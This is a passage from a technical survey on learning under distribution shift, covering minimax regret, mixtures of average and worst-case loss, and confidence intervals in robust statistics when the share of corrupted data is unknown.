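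Their simulations also show that a good criterion can be poorly implemented. In one, with three training domains and squared error as the criterion, they measured each model's distance from the ideal worst-case solution. The distance was 2.25 for their own forest, 6.97 for an ordinary random forest that ignored the domains, and 11.88 for a neural network trained with group DRO, even though the network had the right objective.

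Minimax regret has a weakness of its own, which Agarwal and Zhang illustrate with three models:

| Model | Loss in domain 1 | Loss in domain 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects model 2, which does better than model 3 by 0.01 in the first domain but worse by 0.50 in the second. The worst-case rule selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice. The two rules disagree only because model 1 is among the candidates, although neither selects it. Without model 1, model 3's largest regret would be 0.01, and minimax regret would select model 3 too. Adding an overfitted model that does very well in a single domain can change the choice between two others.

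The regret criterion still needs an ambiguity set. Agarwal and Zhang assume that no outcome is more than B times as likely in the target as in the source, and their bound on the extra regret from sampling error grows in proportion to B. Regret does reduce the harm from a large set when no shift occurs, as in the anchor regression example with shifts of up to 5.

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) combines regret with a tail average by minimizing the average regret over the worst share of individual decisions, rather than of whole domains.

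### Mixing the average and the worst case

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, minimize a weighted sum of the average loss on the data and the worst-case loss:

$$\min_{x}\ (1-\theta)\,\mathbb E_{\hat P_n}[f(x,\xi)]+\theta\,\max_{Q\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_Q[f(x,\xi)].$$

Here x is the decision, ξ is the uncertain quantity and f is the loss. At θ = 0 this is ERM and at θ = 1 it is DRO. For values in between, it is DRO over a smaller set of mixtures $(1-\theta)\hat P_n+\theta Q$, where Q is any member of the original set. Tsang and Shehadeh prove that these sets grow steadily with θ exactly when the original set contains the line segment from $\hat P_n$ to each of its members. An ordinary ball around $\hat P_n$ meets this condition.

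The idea resembles a rule Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which weights the best case against the worst. Tsang and Shehadeh replace the best case with the average on the data. An earlier version appeared in *Stochastic Optimization Models for Location and Inventory Prepositioning of Disaster Relief Supplies* (2020). According to Tsang and Shehadeh, its mixed plans were less conservative than DRO plans and performed better after a disaster than plans based on the data alone.

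Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, study the same sum for a ball around the data. They describe it as a trade-off between robustness to unseen data and specificity to the training data. One of their aims is to spare the learner from having to choose a radius carefully. But for some common sets, the weight only rescales the radius. With the Wasserstein formula from the newsvendor problem, a weight of θ has the same effect as replacing the radius r with θr. With the chi-squared divergence and a moderate radius, it has the same effect as replacing ρ with θ²ρ. The weight is more useful when the set has no radius to adjust, such as one defined only by a mean and a variance.

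Both papers also prove that some weight gives an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable cost. ERM's estimate is too low on average, because ERM picks whichever decision looks best in the sample, and DRO's is usually too high, so some weight in between balances the two errors. This weight depends on the true distribution, which the learner doesn't know. The proofs also assume that the data come from the target, so they address only sampling error and don't show which weight to use under a real shift.

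### Whether a share is easier to choose than a distance

One objection to these proposals is that α and θ are further assumptions about shift. This seems right for θ, which often amounts to a smaller radius and is no easier to interpret than the radius itself. α is easier to defend, because a hospital administrator can probably say whether a model that fails in one hospital out of twenty is acceptable, but not whether a Wasserstein radius of 0.3 is.

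Even α may be hard to specify. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) presents a method that lets a model's operators set their level of risk aversion at deployment, but acknowledges that they may struggle to state that level precisely.

The larger difficulty is that α expresses only how much failure the learner will tolerate. The assumption about shift is in $\mathcal Q$, because α is a probability of success only if future domains are drawn from the same distribution as the training domains. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this is rarely true, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They propose selecting 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data and deploying the model in all American hospitals. This approach would not cover hospitals that open later.

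This assumption can also fail by being over-aggressive, even though it specifies no distance. Suppose that in the two-group example the share of domains where A is the better model falls from 93% to 70% after training. A learner with α = 0.9 has already chosen A, so it now has the worse model in 30% of domains instead of 7%.

Random sampling at least makes the assumption testable. If a finished model stays within its loss limit in 90 of 100 randomly chosen hospitals that it was not trained on, the true share of hospitals where it would do so is probably between about 82% and 95%. No comparable check exists for a radius when the learner has data from only one source domain.

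### When the worst case is the right criterion

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) describes conservatism as an obstacle to the use of robust methods, except where extreme caution is warranted. Such caution is warranted, for example, when an opponent chooses the target distribution. Spammers look for the messages that a filter handles worst, so the past frequency of those messages is a poor guide to their future frequency.

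The worst case also matters when success in most domains cannot make up for failure in one. With α = 0.95, QRM does not limit the loss in 50 out of 1,000 hospitals. If the domains are groups of people, the same people may bear that loss every time. Regret is unsuitable when the loss itself has to stay below a fixed limit, as with a robot's safety budget, because a high loss breaks the limit even if no other model could have done better.

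A sample of domains is not enough to guarantee worst-case performance. A model that succeeds in all of 100 randomly chosen hospitals could still fail in up to about 3% of the rest, at 95% confidence, and the sample does not show how bad those failures could be. A limit on their severity has to come from knowledge of the problem, such as the range of friction a robot can encounter or the capacity of a wind farm.

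## The cost of not knowing how much of the data is corrupted

A method that does well under any shift would be useful when the shift can't be measured. Robust statistics allows a precise test of whether such a method is possible, because its standard problem has one unknown number, the share of bad records in the training data. Methods can produce good estimates without knowing this share, but they usually need it to produce good margins of error.

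### Corrupted records as a distribution shift

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model in which each training example comes from the population of interest with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε. In the simplest version, the population is Gaussian with an unknown mean θ and variance 1:

$$P_S=(1-\varepsilon)\,N(\theta,1)+\varepsilon\,Q,\qquad P_T=N(\theta,1).$$

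The source domain is the corrupted mixture, and the target domain is the clean population. Q can be any distribution, so it can represent typing errors, faulty sensors or an opponent's false entries.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For any event B,

$$P_S(B)-P_T(B)=\varepsilon\,\big(Q(B)-P_T(B)\big).$$

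The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the shift size is at most ε. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) also uses the total variation distance for corrupted training data. This distance measures how much probability moves, but not how far. If 1% of the records are too high by 1,000, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is 10 and the sample average is about 10 too high. This is why *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) gives the average as an example of an estimator that is not robust to large outliers.

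### Estimating the mean without knowing ε

The sample median requires no assumption about ε. Suppose 1% of the records are bad and all of them are far too high. The median of the whole sample is then the 50.5% quantile of the clean part, which is only 0.013 above θ. With 5% of bad records it is 0.066 above θ. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a bound that holds with 95% probability when ε and 1/√n are small:

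$$|\text{median}-\theta|\le\sqrt{2.1\pi}\left(\frac{1.36}{\sqrt n}+\varepsilon\right).$$

Chen, Gao and Ren proved in 2018 that no estimator achieves a better order than 1/√n + ε, even if it uses the true ε.

In harder problems, such as estimating a mean in many dimensions, most robust estimators do need an assumed level β. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, describe the dilemma. The guaranteed error f(β) grows with β, so an over-conservative level costs accuracy, but an over-aggressive one comes with no guarantee at all. Their solution is a form of Lepski's method, which dates from the early 1990s:

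1. List some candidate levels, each a fixed fraction of the one before.
2. Run the estimator once for each level β, and record the estimate $x_\beta$ and the guaranteed error f(β).
3. Call a level consistent if, for every larger level β′, the two estimates are at most f(β) + f(β′) apart.
4. Keep the estimate from the smallest consistent level.

The table gives an invented example.

| Assumed level | Estimate | Guaranteed error | Consistent with all larger levels |
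|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 | 1.2 | yes |
| 20% | 2.7 | 0.6 | yes |
| 10% | 2.6 | 0.3 | yes |
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.15 | no |

If at most 5% of the records were bad, the guarantees for 5% and 10% would both hold, and the two estimates would differ by at most 0.45. They differ by 1.4, so more than 5% of the records must be bad. The method keeps the estimate of 2.6.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose for simplicity that the true level ε is on the list. Every level from ε upwards meets its guarantee, so ε is consistent, and the selected level $\hat\beta$ is at most ε. Therefore

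$$|x_{\hat\beta}-\theta|\le|x_{\hat\beta}-x_\varepsilon|+|x_\varepsilon-\theta|\le f(\hat\beta)+2f(\varepsilon)\le 3f(\varepsilon).$$

Not knowing ε at most triples the guaranteed error. Jain and colleagues also give a version that at most doubles it, and prove that no general rule of this kind can guarantee a factor below 2. *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* (2020) applies the method to estimating the mean of a Gaussian in many dimensions, again with a factor of 3.

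The learner cannot turn this result into a margin of error, because the bound contains the unknown ε. Using the selected level in place of ε doesn't solve this, since it may be far below ε. In the example, the mean is within 0.3 of 2.6 if the true level is 10% or less. If the true level is 40%, the mean is only guaranteed to be within 1.2 of 3.1, or between 1.9 and 4.3. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025) point out in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* that selecting a good estimate is a different task from estimating its error.

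### The length of an honest confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value with probability at least 95%. Here it must do so for every θ and every Q. If ε is known, the median plus or minus the bound above gives an interval with length of order 1/√n + ε, which is the best possible order.

Luo and Gao asked how short the interval can be if the learner knows only that ε is at most 5%. They proved that the best possible length is of order

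$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}.$$

For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the best interval length is of order 0.02 if ε is known and 0.80 if it is unknown, ignoring constants. More data hardly helps when ε is unknown. Starting from 10,000 observations, halving 1/√log n takes 10¹⁶, while halving 1/√n takes only 40,000. Even if the data are clean (ε = 0), the best length without knowing ε is still of order 1/√log n, because the interval has to remain valid in case some of the data are bad.

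At realistic sample sizes, however, the constants matter more than the orders. The next table gives lengths calculated from the published formulas for 10,000 clean observations.

| 95% interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Classical interval, for a learner certain that ε = 0 | 0.04 |
| Median interval that assumes ε = 5% | 0.33 |
| Luo and Gao's adaptive interval | about 1.2 |

A learner that trusts the 5% limit would do better to assume the worst and use the median interval. That interval never becomes shorter than about 0.26, so the adaptive one is eventually better, but only with more data than anyone could collect. A second formula from Luo and Gao takes account of the upper limit on ε, written $\varepsilon_{\max}$:

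$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{\sqrt{\log(n\varepsilon_{\max}^2+e)}}+\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{\sqrt{\log(\varepsilon_{\max}/\varepsilon+e)}}.$$

With $\varepsilon_{\max}$ = 0.05, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 0.07, which is much closer than 0.80 to the 0.02 for a known ε. If the learner can bound ε by about 1/√n in advance, there is no penalty.

The median is nearly as accurate as any estimator that uses ε, the fraction of corrupted data, but a learner that doesn't know ε cannot give an interval that certifies this accuracy. Calibrating a radius on past tasks avoids the problem, but it requires tasks with measured errors, which a single corrupted sample does not provide.

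### How one mean can pass for another

*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) illustrates the simplest proof idea with yes-or-no data, in which about 90% of the observations are zeros and 10% are ones. The data could be clean, with a true rate of ones of 10%, or the true rate could be zero, with 10% of the records wrongly entered as ones. Both explanations give the same distribution of data, so if the learner cannot exclude either, its interval must contain both 0 and 0.1, however many observations it has.

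The same trick works for a population with a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre. Luo and Gao look for a Q that satisfies

$$0.95\,\text{Laplace}(r)+0.05\,Q=\text{Laplace}(0),$$

so that corrupted data centred at r look exactly like clean data centred at 0. Solving for Q gives the density

$$q(x)=10\,e^{-|x|}-9.5\,e^{-|x-r|}.$$

This is a density as long as it is never negative, which holds for r up to about 0.05. So no valid interval can shrink below about 0.05, even with unlimited clean data.

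For a Gaussian population, the corresponding Q always becomes negative at high values of x, because the density of N(r, 1) is eventually many times that of N(0, 1). With r = 0.1, Q is negative above x = 0.56, and with r = 0.012, only above about 4.3. A clean sample of 10,000 seldom contains a value above 4.3, so a Q that leaves out that region would rarely be detected. The highest value in a Gaussian sample of size n grows like √(2 log n), so the largest difference that corruption can hide shrinks like 1/√log n. If a share ε of the data really is corrupted, the most extreme values are no longer reliable evidence, and the imitation has to hold only up to about √(2 log(1/ε)), which accounts for the other term in the formula.

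Luo and Gao's interval relies on the same extreme values. Corruption can add such values, but if it is limited to 5% of the data, at least 95% of the genuine ones remain. If the mean is θ, about 2.3% of the clean values lie above θ + 2, so at least 2.2% of all the data should lie there too. If only 1% of the observations exceed 7, then the mean must be below 5, apart from sampling error. The interval combines many limits of this kind, from both sides and at many distances, and none of them uses ε.

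The method therefore works best when the population has thin tails. A Gaussian tail falls more and more steeply, so comparisons further out locate the mean more precisely. A Laplace tail falls at a constant rate, so looking further out doesn't help. For a uniform distribution, whose density stops abruptly, the best length is of order 1/n + ε even if ε is unknown. When ε is known, the shape of the tails matters much less, and the best length is of order 1/√n + ε for both the Laplace and the Gaussian.

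### Small changes to the assumptions

Huber's model allows bad records to be added but not good ones to be selectively removed. A full total variation ball allows both. It is only slightly larger than Huber's set, but it removes the little adaptation that was possible when ε is unknown. Luo and Gao show that the best interval for a Gaussian mean then stops shrinking. This happens because N(0, 1) and N(0.125, 1) are about 0.05 apart in total variation, so a learner that allows any shift of that size cannot exclude a mean of 0.125 when it sees clean data with a mean of 0.

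An unknown variance has the same effect. The learner can estimate the standard deviation σ accurately despite the corruption, but inserting that estimate into the formula is not enough. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.99σ and 5% corruption can look exactly like one with a standard deviation of σ and a different mean. The best interval then has a length proportional to σ, whatever the sample size, even if the learner knows σ to within a factor of two. If the learner knows ε but not σ, the best interval has the same order of length as if it knew both.

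The favorable results for estimation also depend on the model. Jain and colleagues consider populations of any shape, where the best achievable error is proportional to σ√ε. In this setting, an estimate can adapt to an unknown ε or an unknown σ, but not to both at once. Suppose 90% of the data are at 0 and 10% are at 21. If the data are clean, ε is zero, so an ideal method would find the mean of 2.1 almost exactly. If all the genuine values are 0 and the rest are errors, σ is zero, so an ideal method would return 0 almost exactly. The data are identical in both cases, so no single answer can be right in both.

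### Other kinds of data

Later papers have calculated the penalty for several other problems. The table applies their formulas to n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. It again ignores constants, so comparisons between the two columns are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Problem | ε known | ε unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean, Huber's model | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Success rate of 0.5, 100 trials per observation | 0.001 | 0.05 |
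| Gaussian mean, Efron's model | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian mean in 100 dimensions | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Regression slope, only the noise corrupted | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For success rates, Cho and colleagues find that the penalty depends on the true rate and on the number of trials behind each observation. With many trials, the counts are nearly Gaussian and the penalty is similar to Luo and Gao's. With one trial per observation, the interval cannot shrink when the true rate is 10%, as the example of zeros and ones showed, but it can be very short when the true rate is near 0 or 1. For example, if all 10,000 observations are zeros, any successes must all have been replaced by corrupted data, and an upper limit of about 0.0015 is valid for any ε below one half. For random networks in which some of the nodes are corrupted, Cho and colleagues prove that the best interval does not become shorter as ε falls.

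Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study a milder kind of corruption. A laboratory that sequences cells may include some cells of the wrong type, but it measures all of them with the same instrument. The bad observations can then have any mean, but they have the same Gaussian noise as the good ones. This rules out many of the distributions that could disguise one mean as another, and the best length becomes

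$$n^{-1/4}+\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{\max(1,\log(e\,n\,\varepsilon^2))}}.$$

Halving the first term takes 16 times as much data, which is demanding but possible. If the variance is unknown too, the interval's length cannot shrink faster than $n^{-1/8}$, and halving it takes at least 256 times as much data. No interval that is valid under Huber's model achieves the shorter length when Efron's model holds, so the learner must decide in advance whether corruption can also occur during measurement.

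When data have missing values, not knowing how they went missing sometimes doesn't lengthen a confidence interval. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (Ma, Verchand and colleagues, 2026) lets the chance that a value is missing depend on the value itself, within limits. For a Gaussian mean with known variance and a constant share of such missing values, the best interval length is of order 1/√log n whether or not the learner knows the limits. But if values are missing purely at random, a learner that knows this achieves 1/√n, while one that doesn't achieves only 1/√log n because it can't safely assume the data are that good.

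In many dimensions there is a computational cost as well. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, prove that in d dimensions the best diameter of a confidence set is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(n/d)}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}.$$

Their method for reaching it checks every direction in space, which is infeasible when d is large. A faster version adds a term of order 1/√m to the diameter, and the samples and steps it needs grow like d to a power proportional to m. Halving the extra term therefore multiplies that power by four. Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that a broad class of algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, cannot do substantially better. For estimating the mean, by contrast, fast algorithms achieve the best order of error without knowing ε.

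Linear regression is the exception in the table. Xie and colleagues consider outcomes y = βx + z, in which a share ε of the noise terms z is arbitrary but independent of the inputs x. They prove that the best interval for β has a length of order

$$\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt n},$$

whether or not the learner knows ε. Even if half of the outcomes are bad, the interval is only about twice as long as with clean data.

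With one input x, outcome y and noise z, the ratio y/x equals β + z/x. If x is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of z, then z/x is symmetric around zero whatever the distribution of z. Each ratio is therefore equally likely to fall above or below β, like the toss of a fair coin. With 10,000 observations, the interval from about the 4,864th to the 5,136th smallest ratio contains β with at least 95% probability. Corrupted outcomes spread the ratios out and lengthen the interval, but they cannot push the ratios to one side. With several inputs, Xie and colleagues first remove the influence of the other inputs and then use a smooth version of the same idea. In their simulations with 20 inputs, coverage stayed above 95% even when 80% of the noise terms came from the corrupting distribution.

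The result fails if the corruption can depend on the inputs. Clean data with a slope of zero can have the same distribution as data with a slope of 0.07, slightly less noise and 40% of the outcomes corrupted. No test on the data can distinguish them, so a learner can't check that the corruption is independent of the inputs, as the short interval requires. Justifying that assumption requires knowing how the errors arose, for instance that a faulty instrument recorded values of y unrelated to x.
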